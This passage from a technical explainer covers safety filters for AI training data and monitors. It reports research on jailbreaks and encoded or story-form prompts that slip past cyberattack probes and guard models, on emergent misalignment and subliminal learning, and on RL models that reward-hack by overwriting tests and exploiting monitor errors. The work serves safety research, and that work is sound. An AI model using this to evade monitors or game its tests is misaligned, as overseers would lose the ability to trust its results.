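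For a harmful example, the program computes the gradients for all parameters, then sets those for the kept parameters to zero. The model therefore stores what it learns from the example in the removable parameters. For a benign example, the program switches off the removable parameters while the model makes its predictions. Otherwise, the model might come to depend on them for ordinary text, and deleting them would damage it. An example in the third group trains the whole model normally. When training ends, the developer sets all the removable parameters to zero.

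Selective Gradient Masking is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. The older version blocks the gradient at the activations, the intermediate results of the network's computation. This makes training less efficient because it also changes the gradients of parameters in earlier layers, and it still lets harmful examples update some parameters that the developer keeps. Selective Gradient Masking instead calculates the full gradient and then discards the unwanted part.

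The method may limit the harm from examples that the detector misses. Suppose the labelled harmful examples have already taught the removable parameters a lot about malware. When the model trains on a malware page that the detector missed, it uses those parameters to predict the text, so a large part of the update goes to them. Deleting them later removes much of what the model learned from that page. Some of the sorting therefore happens during training, whereas a developer using a review band sends doubtful examples to a better judge.

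Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the harmful class. They hid the label of a random share of the Spanish stories, so that these trained the whole model like any others. To measure what the model still learned from them, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and different amounts of Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs in order to predict Spanish as well as the masked model does after the deletion. They define

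leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / Spanish tokens the detector missed

Leakage measures how much the final model learns from the data that gets past the gate, while the leak in the earlier sections counts that data. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million missed tokens and ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For a plain filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because nothing stops the model from learning from what the filter missed.

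Leakage fell as the models in this experiment grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as the detector missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. If these rates held in the running example, the model would learn about as much from the 7,226 missed examples as it normally would from 36 to 145.

There are good reasons to doubt they would hold. Spanish made up about 60% of the training tokens, so the removable parameters had plenty of labelled text to learn from, but only 2% of the running example is harmful. Spanish and English also use mostly different words, so a model can easily handle them with different parameters. An exploit and the patch that blocks it are much more alike, so an unlabelled exploit might update the same parameters as ordinary security work.

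The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the updates that unlabelled stories would cause in a trained model. Spanish stories would cause much larger updates to the removable parameters than English stories would, as the theory predicts, but the updates to the kept parameters were similar in size for both languages. The direction of the updates probably matters too, but they leave that for later work.

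In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up about 4% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labeling errors occurred naturally. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The next table gives the results as a *compute penalty*, the share of its computation that an unfiltered model could save and still predict text on the subject as well as the model being tested. A high penalty is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

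| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A 95% penalty means learning is 20 times slower, and a 99% penalty means it is 100 times slower. So the new method removed considerably more biology than either filter, but less of the related science than the strict filter. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% (Shilov and colleagues also give 6%). The filters' penalties for general knowledge are negative because filtering freed computation for training on more text about general subjects.

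A developer who wants a model that is good at medicine may still prefer the weak filter, because they would lose much less with it. Masking is worth the loss when a little leftover knowledge does a lot of harm, or when the detector misses a lot. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues simulated detectors with many combinations of true and false positive rates. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering in most settings with imperfect recall, and its advantage was largest when the detector caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, a range that includes the gate in the running example. But masking preserved English less well than filtering in most of the simulated settings.

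The third group in the table of weights needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Its benign examples were a random 75% of the English stories and 90% of the non-biology articles, rather than the ones a detector found hardest to judge. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured how well they predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous.

Fine-tuning is another way to check whether knowledge is gone. The masked Wikipedia model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model that learned biology normally and then went through an unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. Masking therefore seems to remove knowledge about as thoroughly as never teaching it.

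But such figures vary widely between experiments. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million. The two experiments used different subjects and models, and a model may recover the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it recovers the facts. None of these numbers is a good estimate of how much work an attacker would need to restore a dangerous ability.

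### Harmful content and harmful effect

Even a detector that labels every text correctly can fail to prevent harm, because its labels describe what a text contains, while the developer cares about what the text does to the model. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, and that some text without such knowledge may still improve a model's medical abilities.

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an extreme case. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats. After fine-tuning,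 the student named cats more often when asked about its favourite animal.

No text about cats got through this filter, so it worked perfectly as a filter of content. Detecting such text more accurately or changing the threshold would not have helped, because a detector that looks only for mentions of animals gives the same scores to lists from a cat-loving teacher and lists from an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is then 1 at every score, and the ROC curve is a diagonal line.

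It is less clear how much this matters for real training, because Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but only when the addition's size, called its rank, was neither too small nor too large. When they fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the prompt. In one test with wolves instead of cats, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, when the test used the same standard opening instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in only 12.9%.

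Pretraining changes all the parameters, so this effect may not occur there. However, Nief and colleagues could study only open models, while Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Subliminal learning shows that clean content can carry an unwanted effect, but it gives no reason to expect this often in ordinary web text.

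Visible content can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and they called this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) later showed that it happens under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning. A detector that looks for malicious advice would pass the insecure code, because the code contains none. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

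O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on hazardous biology so that the technical facts were false, then added the results to the training data of a filtered model. They expected this to protect the model further, but its scores on hazardous biology often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better on their tests. If so, the model had not learned anything dangerous, but a filter that removed only true statements would not have prevented the rise in scores.

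Harmful content can even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training. One explanation is that a model has to know what abuse looks like to avoid it. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. A model can pick up these tendencies from almost any kind of text and needs no special facts to act on them.

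Their follow-up fits this idea. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose makers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. But this is one small model, and other differences between knowledge and tendencies could explain the result.

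Rathi and Radford found that removing knowledge can make a model easier to control. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. It may only have learned to refuse when the words were unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used to do harm. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

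*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from benign data that a filter has approved, how much such data this would take, and how the answer changes with model size. Filtering experiments can't settle these questions, because a low score after removing text about a subject shows only that the remaining data did not teach that subject to that model. A larger model might combine harmless facts about chemistry and engineering in ways that a smaller one can't.

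A gate could use a direct estimate of the effect. As the first section explained, the dot product of two texts' gradients estimates how much training on one text improves the prediction of the other. A developer could score each document by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of known harmful text, and Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by influence in roughly this way. Calculating a gradient for every document in a pretraining set would take about as much compute as training on the set, unless the developer could use a much smaller model instead. The estimate also holds only for a small step at one moment in training, and it covers only the harmful effects that the developer thought to include.

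## What happens to a gate when the data change?

Developers choose a threshold using labelled data they already have, then apply the gate to new data, such as next month's web pages or text from another supplier. Even if training itself doesn't change the data, the new data can differ from the old in three ways. The base rate of harmful content can change. The mix of inputs can change, so benign examples tend to score higher or lower than before. Harmful content can also take new forms that the detector recognises less well.

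Suppose the developer in the running example leaves the threshold at 1.645:

| Change | FPR | TPR | Precision | Share of examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 21% | 6.2% |
| Base rate falls from 2% to 0.2% | 5% | 64% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 13% | 64% | 9% | 13.6% |
| Mean harmful score falls from 2 to 1 | 5% | 26% | 10% | 5.4% |

The rise in benign scores is easy to notice because the gate flags more than twice as many examples. The fall in harmful scores is much harder to notice because the share flagged drops by less than one point, even though the leak doubles from 7,226 to about 14,800. A developer could mistake that drop for good news, since the share would be the same if the detector worked as well as before and the base rate had fallen to 0.7%.

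### A new base rate

The base rate doesn't affect the detector's TPR or FPR, but it does affect the best threshold. If 2% of the data are harmful and a leak is about 13.5 times as bad as losing a benign example, the best threshold is 1.645. If the base rate falls to 0.2% and the relative harm of a leak stays the same, the best threshold rises to about 2.80. A gate that kept the old threshold would lose 49,900 benign examples to stop 1,277 harmful ones. Counting each leak as 13.5 benign examples, its total loss would be about 59,700, which is worse than the 27,000 for no gate and the 23,800 for the new threshold.

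If the detector outputs probabilities, the developer can correct them without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula. If p is the posterior at the old base rate π, and π′ is the new base rate, then

corrected posterior = (π′/π)·p / ((π′/π)·p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))·(1 − p))

For a score of 2 in the running example, the posterior falls from 13% to 1.5%. The correction matters most for detectors trained on data with far more harm than the data they will filter. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, 47% of the benchmark samples are malicious. A detector trained on half harmful and half benign data would give a score of 2 a posterior of 88% instead of 13%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that in safety tests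 of models, even a rough estimate of how common a harm is can change what the scores mean.

The developer may not know the new base rate, but can estimate it from the share of examples that the gate flags:

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Saerens and colleagues propose a second method, which uses the probabilities. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every posterior, takes the average of the corrected posteriors as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a small neural network on balanced artificial data and applied it to data where one class made up 10%. Their method estimated 14.7%, while counting the network's decisions gave 18.1%. Correcting the posteriors with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate.

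The base rate of a rare harm is harder to estimate, and 10% was the lowest base rate they tried. In the running example, suppose the FPR is really 5.5% but the developer believes it is 5%. If the true base rate is 0.2%, the formula for counting flags would give an estimate of 1.0%, five times too high.

Both methods assume that the examples within each class look the same as before and that only the class proportions have changed. If this is wrong, the correction can make the results worse. For example, when the mean harmful score falls to 1, counting flags gives a base rate of 0.7%, although the true rate is still 2%. The developer would then raise the threshold to about 2.17, when the best threshold for this harder data is about 1.79, and the leak would grow from about 14,800 to 17,600. Saerens and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed, which was always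 correct in their main simulation. But the test relies on the same assumption, so new kinds of harmful text can make it falsely indicate a change in the base rate.

### A new mix of inputs

The FPR can rise even if every kind of text gets the same scores as before. Suppose 5% of the benign documents are about computer security, and the gate flags 43% of these and 3% of the rest. The overall FPR is then 5%. If the developer adds more technical sources and security texts become a quarter of the benign data, the FPR rises to 13%.

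*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into unknown subclasses and estimates their new shares from unlabelled data after the data change. This covers cases where a plain base-rate correction may fail because the distributions within the classes have changed. The method still assumes that every change comes from the subclasses' shares, so it does not account for a completely new kind of text.

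The clearest measurements of how a new data mix can affect a gate come from long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested cyberattack monitors whose thresholds were set on short prompts. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attack requests but 99.1% of those inside long inputs filled with code, presumably because the harmless tokens diluted the average. Probes that use only the highest-scoring tokens can have the opposite problem. One missed none of the long attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 1.1% on ordinary short prompts to 82% on ordinary long ones.

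The same thing can happen to a pretraining filter that removes a document if any chunk looks harmful, as the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues does. If each benign chunk has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 10 chunks has a 1% chance of removal, and one with 1,000 chunks has a 63% chance. Chunks of the same document are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. But a developer who sets the threshold on short articles and then filters books could lose many of the books.

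Another probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on short inputs. Training it on long inputs reduced this to 1.3%, but raised its false positive rate on such inputs from 0% to 1.2% and took 22 times as much compute. That probe still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Some probes trained only on short inputs did nearly as well on long ones because they processed text in small windows. No monitor was best on every kind of input, so a developer has to test a detector on each kind that the new data will contain.

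### Groups that the average hides

In the example with security texts, the overall FPR of 5% looked acceptable even though the gate discarded 43% of the texts on a valuable subject. Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer may not correct this disparity. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining improved average accuracy on all five of their datasets, but it often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy.

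When the classifier abstained on half of the cases in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more. The results on toxic comments were mixed.

The explanation lies in the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the margins nearest zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises the classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers from 84% to 96%. In a group with the same standard deviation but a mean margin of −0.25, the same rule lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong.

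A review band doesn't help much with a topic on which the detector is confidently wrong, because few of its mistakes there fall inside the band. Jones and colleagues got better results by focusing the classifier's training on the group with the highest loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. However, this training requires group labels, and a developer may not know in advance which topics will cause trouble.

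### New forms of harmful content

Harmful content can also change form while its purpose stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measured this with *jailbreaks*, prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards. Applying known jailbreaks to short attack requests raised the share that the simplest probe missed from 13.7% to 70.5%. The probe that the researchers selected for further work missed only 2.4% of the jailbroken requests. But when a language model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5%, compared with 8.6% of plain requests. Robustness to one new form is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another. Most web text isn't written to evade a detector, so ordinary drift in pretraining data would probably degrade a probe less than these attacks did.

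A new form can even remove the detector's ability to tell the classes apart. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's attention patterns. When both harmful and benign prompts were encoded, for example by shifting the letters, the detector's AUC fell to about 0.5. When only the harmful prompts were encoded, the AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.89, because the encoding distinguished them from the benign ones. At an AUC of 0.5, moving the threshold trades leaks for false alarms at the same rate as removing examples at random.

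Ordinary tests can hide this weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can score well by recognising each dataset's style. The study therefore holds out one entire dataset from training and tests on it. According to Luo and colleagues, the study found that ordinary tests overstate AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

### Calibration on new data

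A detector can keep ranking examples well on new data while its stated probabilities become wrong. The usual measure of this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and then takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_bin/N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

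The ECE is easy to misread when harm is rare. In the running example, a detector that gave every example a 2% probability of being harmful would have an ECE of zero but would be useless as a filter. Overstating the probability by 10 points for every example above the threshold of 1.645 would add at most about 0.6 points to the ECE, because only 6% of the examples are above the threshold.

Guard models can have a large ECE even when they classify well. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%. When it judged responses to jailbreaks, its ECE also depended on which model had written them: it was 9.2% for one model's responses and 37.3% for another's. In a training set that mixes text from several models, the same stated probability would therefore mean something different for each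 model's text.

The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides the detector's log-odds by a constant T chosen on labelled data. With T = 2, a stated probability of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. The method works well if the labelled data resemble the new data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one guard for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%.

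The gain is much smaller if the datasets differ. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports that a temperature fitted on one small dataset and used on others lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another guard's ECE rose from 9.0% to 12.0% on one dataset. Luo and colleagues used a similar correction that can also shift the log-odds by a constant. It reduced the ECE from 4.5% to 0.9% on the original kind of data and also helped on five shifted datasets. But on prompts translated out of English and back, the ECE rose from 4.1% to 17.1%, although the detector ranked those prompts almost perfectly.

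Temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate. A detector trained on balanced data outputs 50% for an example whose likelihood ratio is 1, but at a base rate of 2% the correct posterior is 2%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, and 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the output stays at 50% whatever T is. The base-rate correction adds the same constant to all log-odds, so a developer may need both it and temperature scaling.

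A hard gate, like the reject option, depends only on whether the posterior is above or below the threshold. If that threshold comes from counting labelled examples, neither repair changes which examples the gate removes, because both preserve the ranking.

The best soft gate from the noise calculation gives a score of 1 a weight of 0.76. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, the best weight for that score rises to at least 0.99, but a gate that still uses the old probabilities keeps it at 0.76. Because a soft gate uses the probability at every score, almost every example gets the wrong weight. A hard gate left at 1.645 is wrong only for scores between 1.645 and the new best threshold, which make up about 5% of the examples at the cost ratio above.

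With some detectors, a soft gate would behave almost exactly like a hard one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Choosing a hard threshold for this guard was also difficult, because it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

A good ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right. On datasets not used in training, the models had high AUCs, but even the best had an ECE of about 21%. A developer with a fixed number of reviews could use the ranking to pick the most doubtful verdicts, but the probabilities would be a poor basis for a review band that depends on costs.

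### A fixed threshold or a fixed share?

A developer could avoid a fixed threshold by always removing the same share of examples. In the running example, this means removing the top 6.2% of scores. Such a rule makes the amount of remaining data predictable and doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Here is how it compares with a fixed threshold of 1.645:

| Change | Leak, fixed threshold | Benign loss, fixed threshold | Leak, fixed share | Benign loss, fixed share |
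|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls to 0.2% | 720 | 49,900 | 650 | 60,400 |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 36,100 | 45,000 | 54,100 | 15,900 |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 7,200 | 123,600 | 10,900 | 52,600 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3,900 | 123,600 | 7,200 | 49,000 |
| Mean harmful score falls to 1 | 14,800 | 49,000 | 14,400 | 56,100 |

If all scores shift by the same amount, removing a fixed share of examples restores the original gate exactly. But if the base rate changes, removing a fixed share moves the threshold in the wrong direction. When harm becomes rarer, the threshold should rise from 1.645 to 2.80, but the fixed share lowers it to 1.55. When the base rate rises to 10%, the threshold should fall to about 0.80, but the fixed share raises it to 2.10, because the additional harmful examples take up more of that share. Neither rule helps much when harmful text becomes harder to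 recognise.

A probe's scores can all move together when a developer replaces the model it reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold for an FPR of 1%, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing one released model with another. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.01. In the test where the FPR fell by more than half, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. Changes in the average and spread of the benign scores explained most of the changes in the FPR.

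Shire and Kim compared two ways of resetting the threshold after an update. The first sets it so that 1% of stored benign prompts score above it. In nine tests, this brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target, with recall between 35% and 72%. The second, the fixed-share rule, uses unlabelled traffic and keeps the share of prompts above the threshold the same as before the update. It worked well while 1% of prompts were harmful, but when the harmful share rose to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, for the same reason as in the table.

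Resetting on benign examples therefore seems better than removing a fixed share, if the stored examples resemble the new benign data. Luo and colleagues set a threshold from the scores of their original benign prompts and applied it to a dataset with different benign prompts. It caught 3% of the harmful prompts, while a threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25%. Benign examples also carry no information about new forms of harm. If the mean harmful score falls from 2 to 1 and the benign scores stay the same, resetting leaves the threshold at 1.645 and the TPR falls to 26%. Detecting that loss would require labelled examples from the new data.

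## In reinforcement learning, is it better to drop flagged attempts or to penalise them?

A pretraining filter usually drops flagged documents. In reinforcement learning, the developer can either drop a flagged attempt (screening) or keep it in the update with a lower reward (a penalty).

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, Wong and colleagues' model overwrites the tests. Ordinary training reinforces such a cheat as if it were a good solution.

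### What each method does to the update

GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same problem. In the experiments below there are 16 per problem. If attempt i gets the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The update multiplies the attempt's gradient by this number, so a negative advantage makes the attempt less probable.

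Suppose 3 of the 16 attempts solve the problem, 10 fail honestly and 3 cheat. Solutions and undetected cheats earn 3.5, and honest failures earn 0.5. If a monitor catches all three cheats, the advantages are:

| | Each solution | Each honest failure | Each cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Screening | +1.83 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

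Screening stops the cheats from being reinforced, while the penalty discourages them exactly as much as honest failures. But if the model can't solve the problem and the group has 13 failures and 3 caught cheats, every remaining reward is 0.5 under either method. A group with equal rewards contributes nothing to learning, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows.

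If the monitor misses one of those three cheats, that cheat gets an advantage of 3.6 with screening and 3.9 with the penalty, compared with 2.1 for each cheat without a monitor. Catching two thirds of the cheats therefore reduces the total push towards cheating only from 6.2 to 3.6 with screening, or to 3.4 with the penalty. A document that a pretraining filter misses keeps its ordinary weight, but a missed cheat here can have more than its ordinary weight because it is the only success in its group.

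### A smaller batch or misplaced blame

Screening removes more attempts from training than the monitor flags, because the model learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. Wong and colleagues use 256 attempts per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. If the model solves every problem 20% of the time, about 97% of the groups contain both, so nearly all attempts contribute. If the monitor screens out half of the attempts at random, only 83% of the groups still contain both, and about 107 attempts contribute. If it screens out three quarters, about 38 contribute. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes these numbers lower.

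*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, describes a run in which this went wrong. The monitor came to screen out more than half of the attempts, and the few cheats it missed then made up most of what the model learned from.

Penalising flagged attempts keeps the whole batch but can discourage good behaviour. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Penalising an attempt that contains a correct solution but also overwrites the tests therefore makes the correct code less probable along with the cheating. Some of this effect cancels out over many attempts, because the same ordinary code also appears in attempts that did well.

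False alarms are a bigger concern, especially on hard problems. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group are honest failures and the monitor wrongly flags one. With screening, the group produces no update. With a penalty of 3.0, the flagged attempt gets an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others gets +0.26, so the model learns to repeat 15 wrong answers because the monitor did not flag them.

### How large a penalty has to be

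A penalty works best when it makes cheating less rewarding than an honest attempt. Let P be the penalty and a the share of honest attempts that succeed. On average, a cheat earns 3.5 − P·TPR, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3a − P·FPR. Cheating is therefore less rewarding when

P · (TPR − FPR) > 3 · (1 − a)

The term in the first bracket is Youden's index. With the standard penalty of 3.0 and a success rate of 20%, the index has to be above 0.8, which few real monitors achieve. Doubling the penalty lowers the requirement to 0.4.

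Wong and colleagues do this calculation for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A cheating attempt earns an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if 35% of honest attempts succeed. If 20% succeed, which is closer to the rate at the start of training, both would earn 0.8.

The requirement is strictest on problems that the model never solves. *Steering RL Training* reports a run with a 90% accurate monitor in which cheating took over. In that run too, a cheat earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The study estimates that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered a cheat's average reward to −0.1.

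Easier problems should help for the same reason. Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the untrained model solved 20% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, cheating took over in every run on the harder set and in 60% of runs on the easier one. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay the cheating.

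### The first comparison

*Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 200 steps with three random seeds per method. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its attempts. After training without a monitor, it cheated on 79% of the test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem and overwrote the tests anyway.

A perfect monitor, which used the true labels, reduced cheating to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. Some cheating survived perfect screening because an attempt was labelled as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and its code failed the real ones. Attempts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the update with full reward, so the model could still learn to overwrite tests.

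The study also tested four imperfect monitors. Two used the true labels with some flipped at random, for accuracies of 90% and 70%. The other two were a probe and a language model acting as a judge. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (p = 0.03). But cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

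That second difference is weak evidence. Across five monitors and three seeds, 4 of 15 runs failed with one method and 1 of 15 with the other. If the two methods failed equally often, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The difference is consistent with the arithmetic, though, because screening never makes a cheat less probable.

Most surprisingly, the probe prevented cheating in all three runs when used as a penalty, although it was only about 80% accurate during training. The 90% accurate monitor with random errors failed in one of three runs. Screening with the same probe also failed once, and screening with the judge failed twice.

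### Ten seeds and real monitors

Wong and colleagues extended the programming runs to 400 steps and used ten seeds. They count a run as a failure if cheats outnumber correct solutions, or if the rate of correct solutions falls below half the untrained model's rate.

Perfect screening looked much worse in these longer runs, with cheating taking over in 4 of 10. If 40% of runs fail, three seeds will show no failure 22% of the time, so the earlier result may have been partly luck. To prevent this, Wong and colleagues propose screening with a low threshold, so that the monitor also catches attempts that merely resemble cheating. A perfectly accurate but too narrow label can be worse for this purpose than a broad one with many false alarms.

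They then tried ordinary penalties with two realistic monitors. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which was 86% accurate on stored answers. The other was a probe trained on general examples of deception, which was 76% accurate. Most runs still failed with either monitor. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

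Monitors with random errors did at least as well, even at 70% accuracy. Youden's index is 0.4 at that accuracy, so by the calculation above, cheating should still have earned more reward on average. Average reward therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Random errors also have no pattern for the model to learn, while a real monitor's errors usually do.

There is some theory behind the tolerance for random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study GRPO when the check for correct answers makes random mistakes. If J is Youden's index for that check, p the probability of a wrong answer, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then in their model

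rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

As long as J is above zero, wrong answers therefore become rarer, and noise in the check slows the learning without changing its final outcome. This condition on J is much weaker than the requirement for penalties, because the noisy check is the only source of reward in that model, whereas a penalty has to outweigh the reward already given for cheating.

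With limited training, slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that models in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment scored between 14.6 and 16.0 at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude more broadly that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

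### How much influence the monitor should have

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affects the reward. Their measure, *monitor reward dominance*, is the average size of the penalty divided by the average of the other rewards, over the first 20 steps. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, so that the other rewards average 1.1. A monitor that flags 10% of attempts with a penalty of 3.0 lowers the average reward by 0.3, so its dominance is about 0.27. Doubling either the penalty or the share of attempts flagged doubles the dominance.

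They compared a graded penalty, proportional to the monitor's score, with a thresholded penalty and screening. The graded penalty reveals the most about the score, and screening the least. They also tried several thresholds and penalty weights of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution.

Higher dominance went with fewer failed runs (a correlation of −0.65). Small penalties and high thresholds did not stop the cheating at all. The probe's error rates on stored answers suggest why. The averages in this table assume a thresholded penalty of 3.0 and a success rate of 20%:

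| Intended FPR | Actual FPR on programming answers | Recall | Average reward for a cheat | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The researchers calibrated the probe on data that contained no programming answers, and the intended rates come from that data. Lowering the threshold only reduces the advantage of cheating from 2.0 to 1.0. A double penalty would give honest attempts the advantage at the two lower thresholds, though only by 0.1 at the middle one.

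Giving the monitor more influence can also make training collapse. This happened in 40% of runs with the graded penalty at double weight, where the model ended up giving only wrong answers that the monitor didn't flag. A graded penalty lowers the reward for almost every attempt. At double weight, the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct solution, which left little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such collapses were rare overall (12 of 670 runs), and all were in the programming task.

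### Changes inside the model

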